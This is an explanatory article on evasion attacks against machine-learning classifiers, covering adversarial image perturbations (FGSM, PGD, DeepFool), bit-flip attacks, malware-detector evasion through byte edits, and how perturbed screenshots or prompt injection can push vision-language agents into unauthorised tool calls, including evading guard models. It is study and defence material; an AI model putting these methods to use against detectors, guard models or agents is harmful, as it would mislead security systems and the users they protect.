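# Evasion attacks on deployed classifiers and the unauthorised tool calls they can cause

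## What evasion attacks are and how they reach tools

An evasion attack is a deliberate change to a trained machine-learning model's input that makes the model give a wrong output. The attacker changes only the input, such as a photograph, program file, email or screenshot, and not the training data or the model's internal numbers. The altered input is called an adversarial example. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) dates the first demonstrations on spam filters to 2004 and the discovery that image-recognition networks share the weakness to 2013. Its taxonomy, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes, supplies most of the field's standard names.

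For years, the harm from an evasion attack was limited to the effects of a wrong label, such as a junk message reaching the inbox or a virus getting past the scanner. Models now also run inside agents, which are programs that click links, send messages, make purchases and run commands according to the model's output. If an attack makes the model misread its input, the agent can take an action that nobody authorised.

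A classifier takes an input, computes a score for each label in a fixed set, and returns the label with the highest score. An image classifier may have 1,000 labels, while a malware detector usually has two. Training adjusts the model's weights, often millions of numbers, until the scores fit a large set of labelled examples. The weights then stay fixed while the model is in use. Inputs that get one label are separated from inputs that get another by a boundary where the two scores are equal, and the attacker looks for a small change that moves an input across it.

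### Bits, bytes and grey levels

Every input reaches the model as a string of bits. An ordinary colour image has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, each an eight-bit value from 0 to 255. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for classifiers, therefore has 150,528 numbers, or about 1.2 million bits. A program file is a sequence of bytes that contains both instructions and data. Text is a sequence of character codes. In the usual encoding, the Latin letter "a" takes one byte, while the Cyrillic letter of the same shape takes two bytes, both different from the Latin letter's.

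"Bit-level" manipulation covers several operations with little in common. It can mean slightly changing brightness values in an image, replacing or adding bytes in a file, or swapping or inserting characters in a text. Flipping a single bit can turn "cat" into "bat". On Intel-compatible processors, the short instructions for "jump if equal" and "jump if not equal" differ in one bit, so flipping that bit can reverse a decision in a program.

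The number of flipped bits is a poor measure of how much an image has changed, because every flip counts the same regardless of its effect on brightness. In an eight-bit greyscale pixel, the top bit is worth 128 grey levels and the bottom bit is worth one. Moving a pixel from 127 (01111111 in binary) to 128 (10000000) flips all eight bits but changes its brightness by one grey level, less than 0.4% of the range, which no viewer would notice. Moving it from 0 to 128 flips one bit and turns black into mid-grey.

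Researchers measure the numerical difference instead. If x is the original input and x′ the altered one, the perturbation is δ = x′ − x, and the attacker must keep its size within a limit, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) explain in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* how the choice of measure shapes the attack. Limiting the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single value, permits small changes everywhere, while limiting the L0 norm, which is the number of values changed, permits large changes in a few places. Studies of images mostly use L∞, and "perturbation budget" here means the most that any one input value may change. A budget of 8/255 lets each value move by up to eight grey levels in either direction. A change from 127 to 128 uses an eighth of that budget, and a change from 0 to 128 is sixteen times the budget.

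The perturbation budget is a proxy for whether a person would notice the change, or would change their mind about what the picture shows. It fits badly outside images. Text has no values halfway between two letters, an altered sentence has to keep its meaning, and an altered program has to keep running. Vassilev and colleagues cite two studies of network-security classifiers in which methods borrowed from images produced inputs that could not exist in practice. They also describe a chatbot that censored a forbidden word in plain English but gave the harmful information when the same word arrived as a drawing made of typed characters, which changed the text greatly but kept its meaning. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* notes that invisibility may be irrelevant when a fully autonomous system is the only viewer, and that an attacker who accepts fewer constraints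 is more likely to succeed.

### What the attacker wants and what the attacker knows

In an untargeted attack, any wrong output will do. Let F be the model, y the correct label and L the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from a given label. The attacker looks for the δ within the budget that makes L(F(x + δ), y) as large as possible. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a label t and makes L(F(x + δ), t) as small as possible. The two aims are the same for a malware detector with two labels, but very different for an agent. An untargeted attack may only make the agent fail at its task, whereas getting it to send a particular email requires a particular output.

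NVIDIA extended the targeted attack from image classifiers to vision-language models (VLMs), which take images as well as text. The demonstration gave PaliGemma 2, an open model from Google, a picture of a red traffic light and a fixed question about whether to stop or go. A language model scores every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary before picking one, so it can serve as a classifier with as many labels as there are tokens. NVIDIA adjusted the pixels in steps, using the model's gradients. After four steps "stop" still scored higher than "go", by 13.1 to 11.8. After eight steps "go" led by 13.3 to 9.1, and after twenty by 13.7 to 5.6. The same procedure also produced the answer "eject", which the designer of a traffic system would probably not have planned for. The setting was easy for the attacker, who had the complete model, knew the exact question and needed to change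 only a one-token answer, whereas a tool call usually takes many tokens.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs. Some services return scores and others only the predicted label, but according to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods can succeed in either case, typically with fewer than 1,000 queries. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights. White-box tests still matter for systems whose weights are secret, because they show how the model performs in the worst case.

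Transfer links white-box and black-box attacks. The attacker optimises an input on a model they hold, then submits it to the model they want to fool. This works often enough to be useful, apparently because models trained for the same task learn partly overlapping decision boundaries. Of the 65 works on multimodal models that Jain and colleagues tabulate, 36 assume black-box access, 16 white-box and 4 grey-box, and 9 mix several levels of access.

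Criminals may not need optimisation to evade a classifier. Vassilev and colleagues report a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the image classifier in a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, which the attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring pictures.

Studies often report two measures of success. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within stated limits. Attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, and studies define it differently. Suppose a classifier gets 760 of 1,000 images right without an attack and 400 right under one. Its robust accuracy is 40%. The attack success rate is 60% if every wrong answer counts, but 47% if the study includes only the 760 images that the classifier got right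 without an attack. Comparing figures from different studies therefore requires checking how each study defined them.

### Poisoning, prompt injection and flipped weights

Poisoning happens earlier than evasion. The attacker plants altered examples in the training data or tampers with the weights, so the model is already faulty when deployed. Backdoor attacks need access to both the model's training and its inputs, because the attacker first teaches the model to react to a trigger and later has to place that trigger in an input.

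In prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material a model reads, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. In the indirect form, a third party plants them, for example in a web page or an email. Vassilev and colleagues trace the weakness to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel. A person could read and understand a planted instruction, whereas a perturbation of a few grey levels has no such meaning and affects the model only through the pixel values. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) attributes indirect injection chiefly to a failure to separate instructions from content, but classes adversarial examples with failures of perception.

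The NIST index lists evasion under predictive AI, meaning systems that classify or forecast, and prompt injection under generative AI. An altered picture that misleads a VLM agent doesn't fit neatly under either heading, because the technique is evasion but the model is generative. The attacker relies on being able to change material the model will take in, which NIST's taxonomy calls resource control and connects with indirect injection. Classifying such cases by mechanism is more useful. The attack is evasion if the attacker optimises pixel values and injection if the model follows a readable instruction, and some attacks combine the two.

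Bit-flip attacks differ from evasion attacks because they change a model's stored weights rather than its input. In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) attacked ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier, in a quantised version that stores each weight as an 8-bit whole number. Their search ranks the bits in each layer by how strongly they affect the loss, tries the best candidate from every layer, keeps the most damaging flip and repeats. Thirteen flips among 93 million bits cut accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, the level of guessing among 1,000 labels. A hundred random flips lowered accuracy by less than 1%. Flipping the top bit of a weight changes it by 128 steps, compared with one step for the bottom bit, so a bit's position matters as it does in pixels.

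Some networks are more resistant to bit flips. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) reports that the same search reduced four networks to chance accuracy within 6 to 19 flips, but left another, MobileNetV1, at 50.3% on images outside the search batch. In *On the Effect of Bit-Level Parameter Perturbations in Machine Learning*, Raghapur and Stamp (2026) found that their neural networks, trained on Android malware data, generally degraded more gradually.

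These attacks differ from evasion in the access they need and the reach of the damage. The attacker has to alter the memory of the machine that runs the model. The best-known method, Rowhammer, accesses rows of memory so rapidly that bits in neighbouring rows flip, and it requires the attacker to have a program running on the same machine. The damaged model then fails on inputs that nobody has altered. An evasion attack leaves the model intact and affects only the altered input, but the attacker may only need to be able to submit a file or buy an advertisement.

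### From a wrong reading to a tool call

An agent is a model in a loop with software that carries out the actions it names. Each such action is a tool call, a piece of structured output that the software parses and executes. Take a user who asks an agent to open the newest invoice in her mailbox and save it. One turn of the loop goes like this:

1. Observation: the software takes a screenshot and passes it to the model together with the request and a record of earlier steps. An image encoder converts the pixels into the same kind of internal representation as words.
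2. Model output: the model writes tokens one after another, and some of them form a tool call, for instance the name "click" with a pair of coordinates.
3. Parsing: ordinary program code checks that the tool exists and that the arguments have the right form.
4. Execution: the software performs the click with the user's permissions, and a new screenshot starts the next turn.

The perturbation enters with the observation, and no later step in this basic loop rechecks the original scene. Parsing would reject "eject" if no tool had that name, but it would not reject a click on the wrong button, because that button's coordinates are also well formed. A mistake can also persist, because the result of one action becomes part of the next input. Xu and colleagues point to persistent context and multi-step tool use as reasons small compromises in agents can grow into larger failures.

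An attacker can use this loop by altering an image to mislead the model about the situation, so that it takes a sensible but wrong action. The attacker may instead optimise the image until the model writes the tokens of a chosen tool call, as in the traffic-light demonstration but with a longer target output. Some systems add a guard model, a separate classifier that screens inputs or outputs for attacks. The attacker may then have to evade the guard model too, using an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence.

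An attacker seldom needs to control the whole screenshot. In NVIDIA's example of a banner advertisement, the attacker controls one rectangle and optimises only the pixels inside it. NVIDIA's own patches needed placement exact to the pixel, and NVIDIA considered them unlikely to work as physical stickers. That judgement probably applies only partly to screenshots, which have no shadows or camera noise, though scrolling and changes in window size can still move the patch.

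An unauthorised tool call is one that the user did not ask for and would not have approved. There are three kinds, which differ in how easily a check can catch them.

The simplest kind of unauthorised tool call is to a tool the agent should not use for the task at all. For example, an agent asked to summarise a web page might run a shell command instead. Vassilev and colleagues list arbitrary code execution among the risks of a hijacked agent. A short list of permitted tools prevents this, provided someone has written it for that specific task.

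An agent can also use a permitted tool for the attacker's purpose. One example is a model inside an email client that forwards messages to an inbox the attacker controls. An email assistant needs to send email, so a list of permitted tools does not prevent this. The misuse can be detected only from the email's recipient and contents.

The hardest attack to detect is one that makes the agent take a permitted action on the wrong target. The agent might save the wrong invoice, delete a neighbouring file or pay the right sum to the wrong account. The log shows the type of action the user requested, and the error may look like an honest mistake. Evasion suits this purpose well because the attacker only has to make the model mistake one thing on the screen for another, and does not have to control the wording of its output.

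## Image classifiers and changes of a few grey levels

Researchers first studied the weakness behind these attacks in plain image classifiers. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that they could change a network's label for a picture by altering its pixel values so little that viewers could hardly tell. They treated the attack as a search for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label t:

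minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to F(x + δ) = t, with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1

Here ‖δ‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of its squared values. The exact problem is hard to solve for a neural network, so they minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for label t, adjusting the weight to keep the distortion small. This method worked on every network and image they tried. They made AlexNet, a network trained on the ImageNet photographs, label a varied set of pictures "ostrich" with an average distortion of 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 1.7 grey levels.

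Random noise reduced accuracy much less than optimised perturbations did. On MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, yet the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Optimised perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero.

The perturbations also transferred between networks. Szegedy and colleagues trained networks on separate halves of the MNIST training set, computed perturbations for one network and scaled them up to a standard deviation of 0.1. These caused a 98% error rate in a network with a different architecture trained on the same half, and 43% in a network trained on the other half. Gaussian noise of the same size caused less than 3%. It was puzzling that the networks did well on new images yet failed on slightly altered versions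 of almost all of them. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples are too improbable to turn up in a test set but lie close to nearly every test image, much as rational numbers lie close to every real number.

### How small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simpler explanation that applies even to linear models. A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight wᵢ and adds up the products, so changing input i by δᵢ changes the score by wᵢδᵢ. An attacker who can change each input by at most ε can lower the score by subtracting ε from every input with a positive weight and adding ε to every input with a negative one. If there are n inputs and the weights have average absolute value m, the score falls by ε·m·n. The effect on the score therefore grows in proportion to n, even though no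 input changes by more than ε.

Take a two-class linear model for colour images of 224 by 224 pixels. It has 150,528 inputs scaled from 0 to 1, and every weight has size 0.001, some positive and some negative. The model gives a certain image a score of 3, which the usual conversion, 1/(1 + e⁻³), turns into 95% confidence in the correct label. A score below zero means the other label. Suppose the attacker moves every value by 8/255 in the harmful direction, and no value is too close to black or white to move that far. The score changes by

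8/255 × 0.001 × 150,528 = 4.72

and falls from 3 to −1.72. Confidence in the correct label drops to 15%.

If the attacker picks the direction of each change at random, most of the effects on the score cancel out. The typical size of their sum grows with the square root of n, which gives 8/255 × 0.001 × √150,528, or about 0.012. Aligned changes move the score 388 times as far, and flipping the label would take a movement nearly 250 times the typical random one. An aligned attack doesn't need the full eight grey levels. Five lower the score by 2.95, which leaves it just above zero, and six lower it by 3.54, which flips the label.

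Goodfellow and colleagues ran a similar test on a real linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when every pixel could change by up to a quarter of the full range. That is a large change, but the digits are almost purely black and white, and people can still read them afterwards.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, compared adversarial and random perturbations on larger image sets. For each image whose label a gradient-based attack could change, they recorded the length of the smallest successful perturbation found. They then drew 2,000 random perturbations up to a fixed multiple of that length and checked whether any changed the label. For the three sets of small images, they trained many two-class networks, and the table gives median results on test images.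 For ImageNet, they used two existing networks with 1,000 labels.

| Image set | Inputs | Accuracy | Flipped by the attack | Flipped by noise up to 2× as long | Up to 5× | Up to 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 3,072 | 95.8% | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 99.4% | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 2,700 | 98.5% | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
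| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 70.8% | 94.2% | not tested | not tested | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 66.5% | 97.1% | not tested | not tested | 1.4% |

The noise columns count only images that the attack had already flipped. On the full-size photographs, 2,000 random tries at up to ten times the necessary length failed to flip more than 97% of them. A developer who tests a classifier by adding noise could therefore conclude that it is stable when almost every image is open to attack. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Sutton and colleagues, adding noise during training greatly reduced accuracy without making the networks much less susceptible.

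### The gradient methods

A deep network has no single weight for each pixel, but it does have a gradient. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL, lists how fast the loss would rise if each input value increased slightly. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, also supplies this list. Goodfellow and colleagues treated the network as linear near the image, with the gradient in place of the weights. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is

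x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(F(x), y))

The attacker computes the gradient of the loss for the correct label y, keeps only the sign of each entry, +1 or −1, and changes each value by ε, the full budget, in the direction that raises the loss. Discarding the sizes makes sense under an L∞ limit because the limit applies to each value separately, so changing one value by the full ε doesn't reduce how much the others can change. The method is exact for a two-class linear model and approximate for deep networks, but a budget of one grey level was still enough to change the label that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, gave to a picture.

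A single large step can overshoot, because the gradient at the original image says little about the loss further away. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, took many steps of one grey level and recomputed the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe this approach as projected gradient descent (PGD):

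xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(F(xₖ), y)))

In each round, the attacker computes the gradient at the current image xₖ and takes a small step of size α. If any value is then more than ε from the original, the projection Π resets it to the nearest permitted value. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the chosen label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

Kurakin and colleagues tested these methods on Inception v3, another ImageNet classifier, with all 50,000 validation images. The one-step method halved the accuracy even at the smallest allowed change, two grey levels, and allowing larger changes, up to 32 levels, had little further effect. With small allowed changes, repeated steps toward the label the network rated least likely made it misclassify most of the images it had classified correctly.

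An attack may fail because its search got stuck at a weak perturbation, so its failure doesn't prove that a model is robust. Mądry and colleagues examined this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at widely separated perturbations, but their final losses were very similar, with none much higher than the rest. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. Their evidence comes from small images and doesn't rule out rare, more damaging perturbations that gradients don't lead to. They also used PGD for adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images.

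FGSM and PGD take a budget and look for the most damage within it. DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, introduced, looks for the shortest perturbation that changes the label. For a linear two-class model with score f(x) = w·x + b, the boundary is a flat surface and the shortest way to it runs straight along w:

δ = −(f(x) / ‖w‖₂²) · w

Dividing the score by the length of w gives the distance to the boundary, and the minus sign makes the step go toward it. In a deep network the boundary curves, so DeepFool replaces w with the gradient of f at the current point, steps to where the boundary would be if it were flat, and repeats until the label changes. With more than two labels, DeepFool estimates the distance to each competing label in every round by dividing the gap in scores by the length of the difference in gradients, then steps toward the nearest.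 The steps tend to end on the boundary, so the method finally lengthens the whole perturbation by 2% to cross it.

On GoogLeNet, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.19% of the image's own Euclidean length, compared with 4.7% for FGSM, but took 800 milliseconds to compute, compared with 80 for FGSM. The comparison favours DeepFool somewhat because it measures Euclidean length, which FGSM isn't designed to minimise. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also used one FGSM budget for the whole image set, large enough to change the classification of 90% of the images, while DeepFool adapted to each image. DeepFool's perturbations were slightly shorter than those from the original search by Szegedy and colleagues and took far less time to find (about 1 second instead of more than 50 for one CIFAR-10 network).

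### Attacks without the gradient

An attacker without the weights can't run backpropagation but can estimate the gradient from the model's outputs. Higham (2023) explains in *Can We Rely on AI?* that finite differences can supply some of the missing derivatives. The attacker changes an input slightly, submits it and divides the change in the returned score by the change in the input. Probing every value of a 224 × 224 colour image separately would take more than 150,000 queries for a single gradient. NIST puts a typical modern attack at fewer than 1,000 queries, which implies that attackers probe many values together or use a rough estimate.

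A transfer attack needs no queries before the final attempt. Kurakin and colleagues demonstrated such an attack on a phone app that ran a different classifier from the one they used to make their images. When they held printed pictures up to the camera, the app correctly labelled a clean picture of a washing machine but mislabelled the altered versions. The demonstration used a few pictures and gives no success rate. Higham also describes universal attacks, in which one perturbation works on many images and several networks.

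### Why adversarial examples exist

Szegedy and colleagues' proposal that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets has not held up well. Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image along the gradient-sign direction and found long unbroken stretches of wrong labels, whereas isolated pockets would have produced scattered ones. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) also cites the discovery of dense adversarial regions as evidence against the pocket view.

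Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. Designers choose components that respond almost linearly because they make networks easier to train. The success of FGSM supports this argument, since the method assumes a linear response. Szegedy and colleagues' measurements also fit. A linear digit classifier needed an average distortion of 0.062 to fail on every training image, and two networks with hidden layers needed nearly the same, 0.058 and 0.065. Linearity could also explain transfer, if different networks trained on the same task all resemble the same linear classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on digits. When an example misled both a deep network and a linear model, the two gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function network, which is much less linear because it responds only near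 particular points, gave the same wrong label as the deep network in 54.3% of the corresponding cases.

Later measurements contradict the strict version of this account, in which the network is linear between an image and its FGSM counterpart. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) used a method that finds exactly where a network's response along a line changes slope. It found many such changes between the two images, and more in the FGSM direction than in a random one. According to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), the error rate under FGSM on ImageNet also stays between about 63% and 69% for budgets from 2 to 32 grey levels, whereas a linear response would make a sixteen-fold increase far more damaging. Still, a response made of many straight pieces can climb steadily overall, so Goodfellow and colleagues are probably right that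 many small effects add up, even though a single straight line does not describe the network.

The linear account doesn't explain why training produces weights that are so easy to exploit. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that training images contain patterns that predict the label well but make no sense to people and can be overwritten by a small perturbation. Training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, so networks learn these fragile patterns along with the sturdy ones people use, such as the shape of an ear.

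Ilyas and colleagues' main evidence comes from altered training sets. They perturbed each picture until a network gave it a randomly chosen label, then used that label for training. A picture of a dog might be labelled "cat", for example, though a person would still see a dog. Only the fragile patterns predict the labels in such a set, yet a new network trained on it classifies unaltered photographs well. In the reverse experiment, they built a training set that kept only the sturdy patterns, and ordinary training on it produced a network with some resistance to attack. The account also suggests why attacks transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar images would pick up the same fragile patterns.

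Other researchers have questioned how far this goes. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many fragile patterns are bound up with sturdy ones and so may be less alien to people than they look. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that if fragile patterns were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) accepts the experiments but points out that they don't rule out "adversarial bugs", which exploit a blind spot in one particular set of weights rather than a pattern in the data. If the distinction is right, bugs should transfer poorly to other networks, which would have different blind spots.

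A third line of explanation starts from the geometry of spaces with many dimensions. Sutton and colleagues consider an image at distance ε from a flat boundary and add random noise drawn evenly from a ball of radius δ around it. With n inputs, the probability that the noise crosses the boundary is at most

½ · (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

For a classifier with 150,528 inputs, the probability that random noise ten times as long as the shortest attack crosses the decision boundary is less than 10⁻³²⁸. Nearly all directions in a space with that many dimensions run almost parallel to the boundary, so even a long random step makes little progress toward it.

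The formula matches the direction of the experimental results but not their size. For CIFAR-10, with noise ten times as long as the attack, it gives at most about one chance in ten million per try, or 0.02% over 2,000 tries, whereas the observed figure was 40.6%. So real boundaries must curve, or the attacks had not found the shortest route, or both. Sutton and colleagues prove similar results for some curved boundaries. Geometry of this kind explains only why noise fails to reveal a nearby boundary. The accounts based on linearity and fragile features are attempts to explain why the boundary is nearby.

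### A limit on every image classifier

Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, prove a result that holds for any classifier, whatever its design or training. They consider every possible image of s by s pixels with h colour channels and a fixed number of bits per value. A classifier divides all these images into classes. Dai and Gifford call a class "interesting" if it contains at least one image and no more than half of all possible images, so at most one class can fail to qualify. Their theorem is that for any c > 0, in every interesting class, fewer than a share 2e^(−2c²) of the images keep their label under all perturbations of size

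(2 + c·√h·s)^(1/max(p, 1))

measured in the Lᵖ norm. When p is 0, size means the number of changed values. For colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, the formula implies that changing at most 633 of the 150,528 values, about 0.4%, is enough to move more than 99% of the images in any interesting class to another class.

The proof treats images as points in a network and links two images if they differ in exactly one value. In this network, any set that holds no more than half the points has many neighbours outside it. Most of the set's members must therefore lie near its edge, because an interior point's neighbours are all in the set, and a large interior would have more neighbours than the set could hold. Dai and Gifford show that the limit can't be much tighter for classifiers in general, because a classifier that only checks whether an image's total brightness exceeds half the maximum comes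 within a constant factor of it.

Bit depth matters when a change is measured by its Euclidean length. Dai and Gifford prove a second limit, which for the same images and the same 99% is 3.3 + 776/2ᵇ, where b is the number of bits per value and each value runs from 0 to 1. The limit is about 6.3 at 8 bits and close to 3.3 at 16 bits. Finer steps let an attacker spread a change more thinly, so the guaranteed distance to another class shrinks. For comparison, a change of 8/255 in every value has a Euclidean length of 12.2.

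These results don't apply to the L∞ budgets common in image studies. As p grows, both limits approach 1, the whole range from black to white, so the theorem allows some pixel values to change drastically. The theorem also gives every possible image equal weight, and nearly all of them look like static. Photographs are such a tiny share of possible images that all photographs could be in the robust 1%.

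Dai and Gifford point out that the theorem must hold for people too. They imagine a person in a room who labels images on a screen or leaves them unlabelled, and who remembers and repeats any earlier answer. If the person leaves at least half of all possible images unlabelled, which seems likely because most are static, the labelled images form an interesting class. A small perturbation must then be able to turn most of them into images the person wouldn't label. Dai and Gifford's example of a small perturbation is a line drawing of a parachute, laid over a photograph and over static, that changes few values but that anyone can see.

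Human vision falls under the same limit, so the theorem can't explain why networks fail on changes that people don't notice. It rules out a classifier that ignores every small change but allows one that is sensitive to the same changes as people. Nobody should want the first kind, because some small changes alter what a picture shows.

### Rounding, printing and photographing

The gradient methods work with real numbers, while an image file stores whole grey levels. In the worked example, DeepFool's formula moves every value by 5.08 grey levels, or 5.18 with the extra 2%. Both round to 5, which leaves the score just above zero, so the classifier gives the saved image its original label again. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) reports that, in practice, rounding sometimes moves an example back to the correct side when it lies just across the boundary. Some attacks that succeed with real numbers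 therefore fail once the image is stored, although rounding makes almost no difference when the distortion is large.

An attacker can round more carefully. *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (2020) uses optimisation after the attack to choose whether to round each value up or down. *DMS* (2024) uses the gradient to make this choice. In the worked example, moving about 12,400 of the values by six grey levels and the rest by five would flip the label. Methods that take steps of one whole grey level, like that of Kurakin and colleagues, avoid the rounding problem.

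Printing and photographing an image distort it much more. Kurakin and colleagues printed clean and adversarial pictures on an office printer, photographed the pages with a hand-held phone and cropped out the pictures automatically. They took the photographs under normal indoor light, with the phone pointed roughly straight at the page. They used 102 randomly chosen images for each combination of method and budget. They reported accuracy and also a destruction rate, which covers only images that the network classified correctly when clean and wrongly after the attack. The rate is the share of those images that it classified correctly again in the photograph.

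| Method | Budget (grey levels) | Accuracy on clean photos | Accuracy on adversarial files | Accuracy on adversarial photos | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step (FGSM) | 16 | 79.8% | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| One step (FGSM) | 4 | 72.5% | 33.3% | 52.9% | 46.7% |
| Repeated steps | 16 | 72.9% | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Repeated steps | 4 | 63.7% | 12.7% | 48.0% | 52.4% |
| Repeated steps to least likely label | 16 | 71.1% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |
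| Repeated steps to least likely label | 4 | 76.8% | 9.8% | 75.8% | 90.3% |

With about 100 images per row, differences of a few percentage points could be chance, but the method that did best on digital files clearly did worst when the images were printed. Kurakin and colleagues attribute this to the finer perturbations that repeated steps produce, which depend on exact pixel values. The repeated-step methods did even worse on images that the attack had flipped with high confidence. For the least likely label at 16 grey levels, choosing such images raised the destruction rate from 72.2% to 87.5%. In separate tests on digital files, changes of brightness and contrast did little harm to the perturbations, but blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed up to 80–90% of those made with repeated steps.

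Kurakin and colleagues had not adapted their images for printing, so they regarded their results as a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment with six images, a different printer and a newer phone, at budgets from 2 to 16 grey levels. Ordinary FGSM and PGD perturbations all stopped working once printed. This was a worse result for the attacker than in 2016, though six images are too few to say why. The study then changed both methods to calculate the loss from the network's output on the photographed print instead of the digital file. The new perturbations worked poorly as digital files, but in many cases the network classified none of the photographs correctly. An attacker who can test the whole chain of printer, camera and model can therefore overcome much of the distortion it introduces, at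 least under steady conditions. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that the 2016 prints had worked only in front of the camera, with small variations in lighting, distance and angle.

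## Malware detectors and edited file bytes

Malware reaches a detector with every byte as its author left it, because the file doesn't pass through a printer or camera. The security software then acts directly on the detector's verdict, either blocking the program or letting the computer run it.

### How a detector reads a program

A static detector examines a file without running it, while a dynamic detector runs the program in an isolated environment and classifies its behaviour. Most work on evasion concerns static detectors. Some of these use ordinary software to measure the file and give the model those measurements, while others give the model the file itself.

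*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature-based detector that turns each Windows program into 2,568 numbers. These include the file's size, how often each byte value occurs, what the headers list, the details of any digital signature, and matches with 76 telling pieces of text. The classifier adds up the scores from a set of small decision trees.

A raw-byte detector feeds the file straight to a neural network. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) compares 30 static detectors, including MalConv, which reads up to two million bytes. MalConv can't treat a byte as an amount, the way an image classifier treats a pixel, because numerically close byte values may belong to unrelated program instructions. It instead replaces each byte value with a list of eight numbers learned in training, so training determines which values count as similar.

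### Changes that leave behaviour alone

An altered program must still load, run and do what it did before, but the file doesn't have to look the same, so an attacker can make changes far larger than any allowed in image studies. The largest change in EXE-Bench added megabytes. The benchmark measures changes by the number of bytes inserted, deleted or replaced, because a limit on how much each byte's value may change makes little sense for programs.

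Random edits would soon break a program, but file formats contain areas that can be changed without affecting how the program runs. Windows programs still carry a DOS-era header for compatibility. Their sections start at regular boundaries, which leaves gaps between them, and the file may also contain data that Windows ignores when it loads the program. Harmless programs have these areas too, so their presence doesn't show that a file is malicious. A detector that analyses the whole file also analyses these areas, so its input can change while the computer executes the same instructions.

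An optimiser attacking a feature-based detector may find a list of 2,568 numbers that the model labels harmless, but there may be no working program with those measurements. One edit usually changes several features. Adding text makes the file larger, shifts the byte frequencies and may match one of the suspicious patterns, while lowering a count may require deleting something the program needs. Researchers call this problem the gap between feature space and problem space. Many attacks avoid it by starting from edits that should preserve the program's behaviour, trying variants on the detector and keeping those with the least suspicious scores.

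Even then, the result may not work. *Tarallo* (2025) attacks dynamic detectors by adding system calls to a program. The original and altered malware, each run five times, behaved the same in 89% of cases, though chance variation between runs may explain some of the differences. In *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025), attacks got past the proposed defence 29.3% of the time, but only 24.9% after checks on the files' structure and function. Studies that report success on feature vectors alone probably overstate what an attacker could achieve with the same method.

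### Android apps in 2016

Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, adapted a gradient attack from images to Android apps. Their dataset, DREBIN, held 123,453 harmless apps and 5,560 malicious ones. They represented each app as a string of 545,333 bits, each recording whether the app had a certain feature, such as asking to use the camera or containing a particular web address. Nearly all the bits were zero, and the average malicious app had 62 of these features.

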